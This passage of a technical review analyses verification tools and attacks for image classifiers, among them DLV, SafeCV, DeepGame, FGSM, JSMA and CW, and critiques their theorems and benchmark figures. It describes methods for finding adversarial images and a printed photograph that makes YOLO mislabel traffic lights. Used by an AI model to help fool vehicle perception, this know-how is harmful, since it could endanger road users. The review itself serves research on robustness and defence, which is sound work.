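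They give the distance between the two stop signs as 0.045 in L1 and 0.19 in L2. These figures cannot be the plain norms, because the L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 norm. They are probably averages per dimension, the mean absolute change for L1 and the root mean square change for L2. If so, the plain L2 distance is about 10.5, since the picture has 3,072 dimensions. A reader who compared 0.19 directly with an L2 radius from one of the later tools would greatly underestimate the change.

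The largest network in the experiments was VGG16, which has 138,357,544 parameters and sorts colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. DLV started in the second layer, which has 3,211,264 dimensions, and could select up to 20,000 of them. For one photograph of a street sign, it made 6,346 dimensional changes before finding a counterexample that the network labelled "bird house". For another street sign, it reported safety after searching 20,000 dimensions. In other counterexamples, the network confused similar dogs, such as a boxer with a Rhodesian ridgeback.

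At the time, no verifier that encoded the whole network as constraints could handle one this large. But the searches that returned "safe" covered only a small part of the layer. Huang and colleagues concede that verification time grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

### Comparison with FGSM and JSMA

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks, neither of which is designed to prove anything. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel's value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error. JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, calculates how strongly each pixel affects each output, then changes a few pixels to make the network more likely to give the image a chosen wrong label.

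The first comparison of FGSM, JSMA and DLV used one handwritten 7. FGSM did not change the label until ε reached 0.4, when the network classified the digit as a 9. JSMA changed the label to 3 with an average L2 distance of 0.17. DLV, using a multi-path search on the input pixels, also changed it to 3, with a distance of 0.14. The last two methods could change a pixel by its full range, so these distances correspond to about 23 altered pixels for JSMA and 15 for DLV. Trying many orders can therefore beat a fixed rule for choosing pixels, though this is only one image.

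The larger comparison used 500 random MNIST images. DLV ran a single-path search in the first hidden layer, with three limits on the number of dimensions. For JSMA, θ controls how much each pixel changes. The distances again appear to be averages per pixel, and they cover only the images for which the method succeeded.

| Method and setting | Images with label changed | Average L1 | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
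| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At success rates of 97 per cent or more, JSMA made the smallest changes and FGSM the largest, with DLV in between. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes but tried all ten classes in that time, so the two were similar in speed. FGSM was much faster than either. Single-path DLV was therefore no better than JSMA as an attack, so the reason to use it has to be what we can conclude when it finds no adversarial example.

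### Does DLV find every misclassification?

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues limit the guarantee to "the given region and family of manipulations". On a narrow reading, this means the search will find any misclassified point on the ladders, which an exhaustive search of the tree does by visiting every point. But a user wants to know whether any image in the region has the wrong label, and the search can determine that only if the manipulations are minimal.

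Later surveys disagree about DLV, partly because some of them omit this condition. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the method sound and complete, and concludes that if it finds no adversarial example, none exists for the region and manipulations considered. Liu and colleagues count the original DLV as sound only if its search tree is minimal. Their own version does not treat an unsuccessful search as proof. It answers "holds" only if separately calculated bounds on the network's outputs show that the label cannot change, so it is sound but not complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* similarly notes that methods that calculate bounds for every unit account for all the values a unit can take, while discretisation checks only selected ones.

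The working tool also relaxes the refinement between layers. Huang and colleagues found that exact refinement led to very small steps and too much computation, so they let a chain of steps miss its target if the target lies in the box between two successive points no more than a distance ε apart. This ε is a precision setting unrelated to the ε of FGSM. They set it to 0.1 in the two-dimensional example and to 1.0 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, where the step size was also 1.0. Theorem 3 assumes that the chain hits its target exactly. With a positive ε, a search in a later layer can pass close to a misclassified activation without landing on it, so a safe result there no longer guarantees even that the earlier layer's points are safe.

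The choice of dimensions leaves a larger gap. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) object in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that DLV assumes only some hidden units are relevant to each input. The tool could miss an adversarial example that changes one of the other units, so in their view it cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The 500-image comparison shows that this matters in practice. DLV found adversarial examples for 52.3 per cent of the images with 75 dimensions and for 98 per cent with 450. For at least 45 per cent of the images, only the larger search found one. This is consistent with the theorems, because selecting fewer dimensions makes the region smaller, but "safe for 75 dimensions" is weak evidence that an image has no adversarial example nearby.

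Even among the selected dimensions, DLV can miss misclassifications if the features are not independent. If changing the label requires a particular combination of values from two features, a single-path search finds it only if it holds the first feature at the right values while searching the second. A multi-path search tries more combinations, but it is guaranteed to converge only with an unlimited number of samples.

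### How far the discreteness of pixels helps

Huang and colleagues defend their use of finite steps by pointing out that pixel values in digital images are discrete, so a search that moves one grey level at a time cannot skip an image. This is a good argument in the input layer, because if a network changes its label only at points between two neighbouring 8-bit images, no image file can trigger the change.

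In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 tools that produce adversarial examples. For 14 of them, some examples stopped working when real-numbered pixel values were rounded to whole numbers. DLV was one of the six that lost none. It found adversarial examples for 18 of 20 MNIST images, and all 18 still fooled the network after rounding. This is good evidence that the counterexamples DLV reports are real, but it does not show how many it misses. Bu and colleagues list DLV as an incomplete verification method.

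Huang and colleagues describe a search in unit steps as "exhaustive, albeit impractical", and their image experiments used much larger steps. On the rescaled range from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004. On the input pixels of the handwritten 7, DLV could change a pixel by 1.0, the full range from black to white, which skips the 254 grey levels in between. The discreteness of pixels doesn't justify skipping them.

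Hidden layers have no smallest step of this kind. A finite set of images can produce only a finite set of activations, but these do not lie on a regular grid because they are weighted sums of real numbers. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes a sum in the first hidden layer by the pixel's weight divided by 255. The weight would have to be 255 to change the sum by 1.0, the step that DLV used for MNIST, and weights in an ordinary network are far smaller. The activations of neighbouring images therefore fall between the points that DLV visits, and many of those points correspond to no image.

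Exact refinement could in principle extend the argument about pixels to the hidden layers. The search would have to start at the input with steps of one grey level, and the manipulations in each later layer would have to pass exactly through the activations of all those images. But for MNIST, CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and VGG16, Huang and colleagues started in the first or second layer after the input and set the step size there by hand, so these searches had no grid of input images to refine.

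When the search starts in a hidden layer, a report of safety also gives no distance in pixels. For the second street sign, DLV searched a box of activations in which 20,000 dimensions could vary and the other 3,191,264 kept their original values. Changing a single pixel in the photograph will usually alter some of those fixed values, which puts the new image outside the box. The result therefore gives no positive lower bound on the maximum safe radius. A counterexample from the same search does give an upper bound, because DLV maps it back to an image.

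Huang and colleagues note in their later survey that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee that manipulations are minimal. Their later tools rely on this guarantee to get from a finite search to a proof.

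## Finding adversarial examples by changing image features

DLV needs access to a network's weights and activations, whereas Wicker and colleagues designed SafeCV to use only the outputs. SafeCV gives the network an altered image and uses the resulting confidences to choose the next alteration. A user can thus test a network whose weights are secret. An earlier method for such cases trains a second network to imitate the first and then attacks the imitation, but it has to query the original network many times to collect training data.

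It is difficult to know where to begin any such search because an image can have millions of dimensions. Kwiatkowska gives the example of a 4,000 by 2,000 pixel photograph of a tree, which has 24 million. SafeCV begins with the parts of the picture that stand out visually. Wicker and colleagues reason that the structure of an image must play a part whenever a visual system mistakes one object for another, so changes to that structure are the most likely to cause an error.

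### From keypoints to a probability map

SafeCV finds the prominent parts of an image with SIFT. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. It then compares each pixel in the resulting images with its neighbours, including those at the adjacent levels of blur. A pixel that is lighter or darker than all of them becomes a keypoint. SIFT then shrinks the image by half and repeats the process to find larger spots.

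For each keypoint, SafeCV keeps the coordinates, size and response strength, which is higher for spots that persist across many scales. According to the instructions for a copy of *SafeCV* on GitHub that another user repaired, the program first enlarges images smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, including those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, to get a good map from them.

The keypoints themselves cover only a few pixels. SafeCV turns each one into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill of probability centred on the keypoint, with a width that depends on the keypoint's size. Each hill has a weight, which is the keypoint's response strength divided by the total for all keypoints. If a picture has three keypoints with strengths 5, 3 and 2, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A Gaussian mixture is the weighted sum of such hills. Writing φ for a weight and G₁(p), G₂(p) and so on for the height of each hill at pixel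 p, the map is

G(p) = φ₁G₁(p) + φ₂G₂(p) + … + φₖGₖ(p)

Both the preprint and the published paper by Wicker and colleagues have a product here where the sum should be. If two keypoints of equal size lie in columns 5 and 25, the sum gives a map with a peak at each, while the product gives a single peak at column 15, halfway between them, where there may be nothing of interest. The weights would also have no effect on which parts of the image are searched, because in a product they only multiply the whole map by a constant.

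A second problem is that the printed formula mixes the rows and columns separately, so even with a sum, keypoints at (5, 5) and (25, 25) would produce false peaks at (5, 25) and (25, 5).

The search that Wicker and colleagues describe avoids both problems. It picks a keypoint with a probability equal to its weight, then picks a pixel from that keypoint's hill, which is exactly a draw from the weighted sum. The code seems to do the same, since it depends on pomegranate, a Python library for probability models whose mixtures are weighted sums. The product is therefore very probably a misprint. The code may also differ from the paper in how it sets the spread of the hills. The GitHub instructions list the spread as a user setting, while in the paper it comes from the size of each keypoint.

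The search can pick any pixel, because a Gaussian never reaches zero, but it hardly ever picks one far from a keypoint. Five standard deviations from the centre, the Gaussian's height is about four millionths of its peak. This is a weakness when a network relies on plain background, as Wu found that some do, because areas such as clear sky have few keypoints. SafeCV adjusts the weights during the search according to how the network responds, but this only helps where SIFT has already found a keypoint.

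### The two players

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a turn-based game between two players. Player I picks a keypoint, then player II picks one or more pixels near it and decides whether to raise or lower their values. The program makes the change and runs the network on the new image, and player I moves again. In the experiments, each turn changes one pixel to either the highest or lowest value in the range.

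A play ends when the network gives the wrong label the players are looking for, or when the image is further than d from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the distance. If distance is the number of altered pixels, an adversarial example with four altered pixels earns 0.25, and one with 20 earns 0.05. A play that goes beyond d without success earns slightly less than 1/d, so the search treats it like a very distant adversarial example. An early version of the preprint also penalised changes to the keypoint map, but the published version uses only the distance.

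Player II can have one of three roles. A cooperator has the same goal as player I, which is to find the nearest adversarial example. An adversary tries to prevent player I from finding one. "Nature" picks pixels at random from the probability map. Player II cooperates in all the reported experiments, so the game there splits one very large choice into two smaller ones, first an area of the picture and then a pixel within it.

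The game is still far too large to solve exactly. Wicker and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) states for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet images.

### Monte Carlo tree search

SafeCV explores the game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It builds only part of the tree of possible plays and uses random play to estimate how good each move is. The root is the original picture, its children are pictures with one change, their children have two changes, and so on. Each node stores its number of visits and the total reward from them. The search repeats four stages.

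The first is selection. Starting from the root, the program moves down the tree until it reaches a node whose children it has not yet added. At each step it weighs the children by the formula

average reward + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of visits to the parent and nⱼ the number of visits to the child. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose a parent has had 20 visits. Child A has had 15 of them, with an average reward of 0.20, and child B has had five, with an average of 0.10. A scores 0.20 + 0.63 = 0.83 and B scores 0.10 + 1.09 = 1.19, so the formula favours B even though A has done better so far.

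The second stage, expansion, adds that node's children to the tree. In the third, simulation, the program plays on at random from each new child until the play ends, choosing keypoints by response strength and pixels by the probability map. In the fourth, backpropagation, it adds the reward to every node on the path back to the root and adds one to each node's visit count. A change that tends to lead to nearby adversarial examples therefore has a high average reward, and the program visits it more often.

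After a set time, the program makes the root's child with the highest average reward the new root and continues from there. This keeps the search short, but every image it visits afterwards contains the chosen change. If the nearest adversarial example doesn't change that pixel, the search can no longer reach it directly. However, the code has a backtracking step that undoes pixel changes a few at a time, so it can remove unnecessary changes from an adversarial example.

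Trimming and searching make a large difference to how many pixels have to change in a large photograph. Using single random plays aimed at chosen labels, without trimming, Wicker and colleagues had to change between 572 and 2,553 pixels of an ImageNet picture. Their full searches on VGG16, which accepted any wrong label, took between 113 and 287 changes. The network classified a great white shark as a tiger shark after 113 changes and a pinwheel as a radio telescope after 287.

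Wu and colleagues changed two parts of the procedure when they reused it in DeepGame. Their version keeps the original picture as the root, and each node stores the best picture found below it. They also replaced the average reward in the selection formula with d divided by the average distance. In SafeCV's formula, the rewards for adversarial examples at five and ten pixels differ by only 0.1, so the second term dominates until a move has had many visits. With d = 30, the new values are 6 and 3, so good moves stand out much sooner.

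### What the search can and cannot establish

Like any attack, SafeCV gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius whenever it finds an adversarial example. The bound is valid even if a formula is misprinted, the keypoints are poorly chosen or the selection rule is badly tuned, though these faults can make it loose. The bound never gets worse as the search continues, because the program replaces its best example only with one nearer to the original image.

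When the program stops without finding an adversarial example, the user knows nothing certain about the radius. Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to find the best play once it expands the whole tree, but no computer can expand a tree with 10⁶⁰ nodes. Wicker and colleagues therefore suggest stopping when the best result has not improved for 1/ε rounds. They set ε to 0.1 or 0.05, so the search stops after 10 or 20 such rounds. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it gives no information about pictures the search never visited.

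The same caution applies to their convergence plots, which show the best distance so far, the current distance and the average of the last ten. When the three lines meet, the search has settled, but it may have found the nearest adversarial example or it may just keep returning to one part of the tree.

When an adversarial example changes very few pixels, it is possible to check whether a smaller change would have worked. Wicker and colleagues show a handwritten 2 that the network reads as a 7 after two pixels change, and a 6 that it reads as a 5. They report that both searches converged in fewer than 50 rounds and that they confirmed the results are optimal. An exhaustive check is feasible for a two-pixel change because it only has to rule out single-pixel changes, and changing each of the 784 pixels to each of the 255 other grey levels produces only 199,920 images. The same check is infeasible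 for an adversarial example with 20 altered pixels.

In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues move each altered pixel straight to the end of its range, so they do not use the conditions under which a finished search would count as a proof. They report that they had "not yet found a network that is safe".

### The first comparison with other attacks

Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV for up to a minute on each of 1,000 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged the L0 distances of the adversarial examples. They compared the results with those of JSMA and CW, two attacks that need access to the network's internals. Huang and colleagues had already compared JSMA with DLV. The JSMA-F version calculates each pixel's influence from the final confidences, while JSMA-Z uses the values before softmax. CW, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, treats the search as an optimisation problem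 and follows the slope of the network's outputs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV, one minute per image | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 |

On these figures, SafeCV does better than JSMA, even though it sees only the network's outputs, but worse than CW. The comparison is rough because Wicker and colleagues ran only SafeCV and copied the other numbers from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the methods were not all tested on the same images.

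The CIFAR-10 column also mixes units, with CW's figure in pixels and SafeCV's in dimensions. SafeCV changes a whole pixel at each turn, so its 9 dimensions could be as few as three pixels, which would have beaten CW. The figures therefore don't show which method was better on colour images.

### The later comparison

Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test when they published DeepGame. They trained one network for each data set and ran six tools on the first 1,000 test images, with a limit of ten minutes per image. They counted altered pixels for every tool and included only images that the network had originally classified correctly. They used L0-TRE as an attack, although its main purpose is to compute bounds.

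| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

In the later test, SafeCV again came between CW and JSMA, but it was now far behind CW on both data sets. It also lost its speed advantage. Wicker and colleagues had said that JSMA needs several minutes per image and that CW is ten times slower still, but in this test JSMA was faster than SafeCV on both data sets, and CW was faster than SafeCV on CIFAR-10.

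The averages cover only the adversarial examples that each tool found, and Wu and colleagues do not give success rates. A tool that failed on difficult images would therefore look better than it should.

Wu and colleagues obtained DeepGame's good results without SIFT or Monte Carlo tree search, so those results are not evidence for either. They grouped the pixels by their effect on the network's output and searched with A*, which always continues from the most promising image so far. They ran the search in a form that finds adversarial examples quickly but can't prove a lower bound. The tools with the lowest averages on MNIST all use information about how particular pixels affect the network's output. Neither paper compares SafeCV with and without its keypoints, so SIFT's contribution is unclear. Wicker and colleagues note that the search would also work from a random map, but more slowly.

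### Why SafeCV's MNIST figure doubled

SafeCV's average on MNIST is 14.1 in the first comparison and 27.96 in the second. Wu and colleagues mention two changes in how they counted, but neither explains the difference. Counting pixels instead of dimensions changes nothing on MNIST, where each pixel has one dimension. Leaving out misclassified images raises the average, because some tools treat these as adversarial examples at distance zero. But the MNIST network of Wu and colleagues misclassifies only 0.64 per cent of the test images, and removing zeros at that rate would raise 14.1 to about 14.2.

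Excluding misclassified images matters more on CIFAR-10, where their network gets 21.7 per cent of the test images wrong. If a similar share of the images in the first comparison counted as zero, the average for the rest would be about 11.5 dimensions instead of 9. That could be just under four pixels, so the later figure of 9.19 pixels would again be more than twice as large, even though the printed numbers are almost the same.

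Search time probably explains part of the difference. SafeCV had a minute per image in the first comparison, but in the second it stopped after 12 seconds on average, well before its limit. The networks may also have differed. The main text of the preprint by Wicker and colleagues describes an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, but the appendix lists one with four, the design that Wu and colleagues used.

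The settings in the second comparison suggest another explanation. Wu and colleagues ran DLV in a mode called "sift_twoPlayer", whose name indicates a two-player search guided by SIFT, and it averaged 13.02 pixels on MNIST and 3.52 on CIFAR-10. Both are close to SafeCV's original results. The GitHub instructions list the two-player game for MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a future addition to the package. The figures of 14.1 and 9 may therefore have come from a two-player search in DLV's code, and the later row labelled "SafeCV" may show the simpler search in the public package. Neither paper confirms this. If it is right, the later table understates the published method's performance, which is close to L0-TRE's on MNIST, though the method takes far longer.

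### Traffic lights

The Nexar traffic-light network takes images of 112 by 112 pixels (37,632 dimensions) and classifies them as red light, green light or no light. It is small, with three convolutional layers, and was more than 90 per cent accurate in the contest.

In the untargeted test, SafeCV altered 4.85 dimensions on average, about 0.013 per cent of the input. The search took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing files. For many images, it needed only eight simulations to find a single pixel that was enough to change the classification. In a 2019 talk, Kwiatkowska said that the attack cut the network's accuracy from 95 per cent to zero, with about three changed pixels per image. This is consistent with the average of 4.85 dimensions, which can correspond to anything from 1.6 to 4.85 pixels.

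The targeted test, in which SafeCV made the network label 500 images green, took 0.21 seconds per image. The images included pictures with no traffic light as well as red lights. In the examples that Wicker and colleagues print, changing a single pixel makes the network label a red light green, with confidences of 68, 78 and 95 per cent.

These are strong test results because anyone can reproduce each failure by running the network. They show that a classifier can win a contest on accuracy and still depend on single pixels. However, they concern only one network, and Wu and colleagues reprint the same figures and pictures without running a new test. Wicker and colleagues themselves call such cases somewhat artificial, since a real car would also rely on other sensors.

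Wicker and colleagues suggest that SafeCV is fast enough to run in a car and support real-time decisions. It is hard to see how this would help with the Nexar network, because if the program can find an adversarial example for every image, a monitor that warned whenever it found one would warn on every image. A monitor could instead warn only when the distance between the image and the adversarial example is unusually small, but Wicker and colleagues do not test whether a small distance predicts real mistakes.

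### The printed photographs

In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples pose little threat to self-driving cars, because a moving camera sees objects from changing angles and distances, which stops the altered images from working. Wicker and colleagues set out to refute this argument. They expected their own adversarial examples to survive a change of view because SIFT finds the same keypoints when an image is rotated or rescaled.

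They photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford and used SafeCV to fool YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in real time. They then printed one of the altered pictures and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO labelled the lights in the altered print as ovens, television screens or microwaves, and in one case as a pizza. YOLO correctly recognised the traffic lights in unaltered pictures taken from similar positions, so the angle alone did not cause the errors.

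This disproves the claim that a change of view always removes an adversarial example, but it gives little evidence of how often one survives. Wicker and colleagues tested a single altered picture, and they do not report how many photographs they took, how many failed to fool the network, or the angles and distances. The camera also moved around a flat sheet of paper, which is easier for an attacker than a real traffic light in a changing street.

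The test also doesn't show that SIFT was the reason for the result. SIFT's invariance concerns where the keypoints are, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will respond in the same way to a few altered pixels once the camera has blurred them into their neighbours. To test whether SIFT was the reason, Wicker and colleagues would have had to print adversarial examples from other attacks as well and compare how many survived.

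Later studies made a much stronger case by designing attacks to withstand changes of view. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues searched for alterations that work on average over many simulated positions and lighting conditions. They made a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network gave the sign their chosen wrong label in 84.8 per cent of the frames.

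Lu and colleagues were therefore right that an ordinary adversarial example often fails when the camera moves, but wrong to conclude that the danger was small, since an attacker can prepare for the movement. How far this applies to cars on the road is less clear. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against one function of a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so hiding the sign in most frames is not enough.

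## Making a finite search count as a proof

A finite search that finds no adversarial example leaves the images between those it tried unexamined. DLV could rule out adversarial examples among them only with minimal manipulations, which nobody can compute in practice. SafeCV and DeepGame instead rely on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's confidences can change as the image changes. Given that limit, every image close enough to a confidently classified one must have the same label, and enough confidently classified images might establish the label across a whole region.

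### A certificate from a single image

Write N(x, c) for the network's confidence that image x belongs to class c. Wu and colleagues assume that each class has a constant h(c) such that, for any two images x and x′,

|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ h(c) · ‖x′ − x‖

Such constants exist for networks made of the usual layers, including convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid and softmax layers.

Suppose a network reads a digit as a 7 with confidence 0.93, its second choice is a 1 with confidence 0.03, and every class has the constant 5. The confidence margin is 0.9. If the image moves by a distance r, the 7 loses at most 5r and any rival gains at most 5r, so the margin shrinks by at most 10r. It can't reach zero before r = 0.09, so no closer image has a different label. In general, if g(x) is the margin at x and H is the largest sum of the label's constant and a rival's constant, then

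maximum safe radius ≥ g(x) / H

This plain Lipschitz certificate needs one run of the network and no search. But a margin can never exceed 1, so with H = 10 the certificate can't guarantee more than 0.1 for any image, however robust the network is. DeepGame's A* search uses the same quotient to estimate how far an image is from a change of label.

### Covering the gaps between grid points

To certify a larger region, one can run the network on more images and join their safe balls together. The grid consists of all images reached from the original by changing dimensions in multiples of tau (τ). It divides the space into cubes of side τ with a grid image at each corner. The worst-placed point in a cube is its centre, which differs from every corner by τ/2 in all n dimensions. For the norm Lk, its distance from a corner is therefore

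covering radius = ½ · n^(1/k) · τ

Balls of this radius around all the grid images leave no gaps. For an MNIST digit, with n = 784, the covering radius is 392τ in L1, 14τ in L2 and τ/2 in L-infinity.

If a grid image's margin is at least H times the covering radius, its plain certificate covers its whole ball. Wu and colleagues call a grid image a misclassification aggregator if a wrong label anywhere in its ball implies a wrong label at the grid image, so when an aggregator has the correct label, every image in its ball does too.

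### SafeCV's theorems

Wicker and colleagues published the first version of this argument with SafeCV. Their Theorem 2 concerns a search that has explored the whole game tree. Some play leads to every grid image, so a finished search has found the nearest adversarial example on the grid. By Theorem 3, if that example is further away than d and every grid image is an aggregator for radius τ/2, there are no adversarial examples within d at all. Theorem 4 replaces the aggregator condition with one on the step size,

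τ ≤ 2ℓ / h

where h is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the "minimum confidence gap". To find ℓ, take every pair of images with different labels, measure how much the confidence in the first image's label changes between them, and keep the smallest change. Wicker and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is both sound and complete.

Two steps in this argument fail. The first is the claim that the balls of radius τ/2 cover the region. Wicker and colleagues measure these balls in L1, so in two dimensions they are diamonds that fill only half of each square. In n dimensions they fill 1/n! of each cube. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 784! has more than 1,900 digits, so the balls leave practically everything uncovered. Wicker and colleagues note that another norm would work as long as the balls cover the region. L-infinity balls of radius τ/2 cover the cubes, so using them would repair Theorem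 3.

The second failure is that ℓ is zero for any continuous network that uses at least two labels. On a straight line between two images with different labels, the label changes somewhere, and images on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together. Their confidences are then almost equal, so the gap between them has no positive lower bound. Theorem 4 therefore requires τ ≤ 0, which no grid satisfies.

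Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images. The estimate will normally be positive, because a finite collection is unlikely to contain two images with equal confidences on opposite sides of a boundary. But it is too large, so a search with a step size based on it is not a proof. Restricting the problem to 8-bit image files can make ℓ positive, but then a grid with steps of one grey level already contains every image, so there are no gaps between grid points to cover.

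### DeepGame's Theorem 1

Wu and colleagues corrected both steps. They use the covering radius for the chosen norm, and they replace the single gap ℓ with the margin at each grid image. Call the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid the grid radius, with the usual convention that it is "greater than d" if there is none within d. Theorem 1 requires every grid image x′ within d of the original to satisfy

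n^(1/k) · τ ≤ 2 · g(x′) / H

where H now refers to the label of x′. If they all do, then

grid radius − ½ · n^(1/k) · τ ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ grid radius

The upper bound holds without any condition, because an adversarial example on the grid is also one in the full input space. For the lower bound, suppose the nearest adversarial example lies between grid images. Some grid image lies within the covering radius of this example, and the condition ensures that the two share a label. That grid image is therefore also adversarial, and it is at most one covering radius further from the original. Theorem 2 in the same paper proves the same error bound for feature robustness under the same condition.

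For the digit above, with distance measured in L2, the condition at the original image is 28τ ≤ 2 × 0.9 / 10, so τ can be at most about 0.0064, or 1.6 grey levels. Grid images with smaller margins require even smaller steps.

Changing the norm also changes the constants. An L2 constant is valid in L1 as well, because the L1 distance between two images is never the smaller of the two. In L-infinity it may have to be √784 = 28 times larger. If all we know is that H = 10 in L2, the original image gives these limits:

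| Norm | Covering radius | Valid H | Largest τ | Plain certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 392τ | 10 | 0.00023 | 0.09 |
| L2 | 14τ | 10 | 0.0064 | 0.09 |
| L-infinity | τ/2 | 280 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 |

The L1 grid needs steps of about a seventeenth of a grey level. In L-infinity, the plain certificate is smaller than one grey level, although a constant computed directly for that norm might be much better than 280.

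The Lipschitz inequality holds trivially for L0 with a constant of 1, because two different images differ in at least one dimension and no confidence can change by more than 1. Wu is therefore mistaken when she explains the absence of L0 in her thesis by saying that the inequality no longer holds. The problem with L0 is that this constant makes H equal to 2, so the plain certificate is at most half a dimension, which rules out no other image. Small L0 balls also cannot fill the gaps in a grid, because an image slightly off the grid in every dimension is at L0 distance n from every grid image.

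### What the grid adds to the plain certificate

At the largest permitted step, the L2 covering radius is 14 × 0.0064 = 0.09, the same radius that checking the original image alone certifies. The two are equal because the condition at the original image is that its plain certificate reaches as far as the covering radius. Checking other grid images inside that ball adds nothing. Changing any 196 of the 784 pixels by one step gives such an image, at distance 14τ, and there are about 10¹⁹⁰ ways to choose the pixels.

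The grid becomes useful only at larger distances from the original image. Wu and colleagues' covering lemma uses only grid images within distance d of the original, but these don't always cover the edge of the region. For example, if every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.6τ, the altered digit is at L2 distance 16.8τ from the original. With d set to 16.8τ, every grid image within d of the original is more than 15τ from the altered digit, beyond the covering radius of 14τ. Subtracting the covering radius from d fixes this, so a complete check out to d certifies safety only out to d − 14τ. Theorem 1's error bound makes the same subtraction, so its conclusion holds despite the faulty lemma.

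A check that improves on the plain certificate must therefore go beyond 0.09 + 14τ, which is at least 28τ because 14τ can be at most 0.09. Changing any set of pixels by one step each gives an image within 28τ of the original, and a digit has 784 pixels, so there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ grid images within that distance, or about 10²³⁶. A finer grid doesn't help, because the same count applies to every permitted step size. The same reasoning gives at least 2ⁿ grid images in the other norms.

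Checking every grid image therefore proves nothing more than a single run of the network does, unless the number of further runs is astronomical. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A practical tool has to avoid checking most of the grid, for example by skipping images inside a ball it has already certified.

### Why Theorem 1 cannot bracket a finite radius

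In L1 and L2, the condition of Theorem 1 fails whenever the grid contains an adversarial example. The theorem therefore can never place the maximum safe radius in a narrow interval just below the nearest adversarial example on the grid, although it appears to do so.

Neighbouring grid images differ by one step in one dimension, so they are τ apart. In L2 the covering ball of an MNIST grid image has a radius of 14τ, so all its neighbours lie well inside. If the condition holds at a grid image, every image in its ball has the same label, including those neighbours. Any grid image within d can be reached from the original by changing one dimension by one step at a time, always moving towards the target, and every image on this path is also within d. If the condition holds at every grid image within d, the label can't change at any step, so all of these grid images have the original label and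 none is adversarial.

Neighbours lie inside each other's balls when ½ · n^(1/k) is at least 1, or equivalently when n is at least 2ᵏ. The minimum is two dimensions in L1 and four in L2, so every real image meets the condition.

L-infinity escapes this version of the argument, because its balls have a radius of τ/2 and stop halfway to the nearest neighbour. A sharper calculation shows how little room that leaves. Suppose two neighbouring grid images x and y have different labels, and let S be the sum of the Lipschitz constants of those two classes. On the way from x to y, the confidence in x's label minus the confidence in y's label falls from at least g(x) to at most −g(y). The distance is τ, so

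g(x) + g(y) ≤ S · τ

The condition in Theorem 1 requires each of the two margins to be at least ½ · n^(1/k) · S · τ. Adding them gives

n^(1/k) · S · τ ≤ g(x) + g(y) ≤ S · τ

This is possible only if n^(1/k) is at most 1, which is false for any finite k when there are two or more dimensions. In L-infinity the factor equals 1, so both inequalities must be equalities. The boundary between the classes must lie exactly halfway between x and y, and the difference in confidence must fall linearly at the fastest rate the constants allow. With S = 280 and τ = 0.0064, both margins would have to be exactly 0.896.

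An ordinary classifier with ReLU layers and a softmax output can't meet this requirement. Between two switches of a ReLU, the inputs to the softmax change linearly, but the softmax turns them into a curve. The difference between two confidences is therefore never linear over any stretch where it changes. So Theorem 1 can't bracket a finite radius in L-infinity for these networks either.

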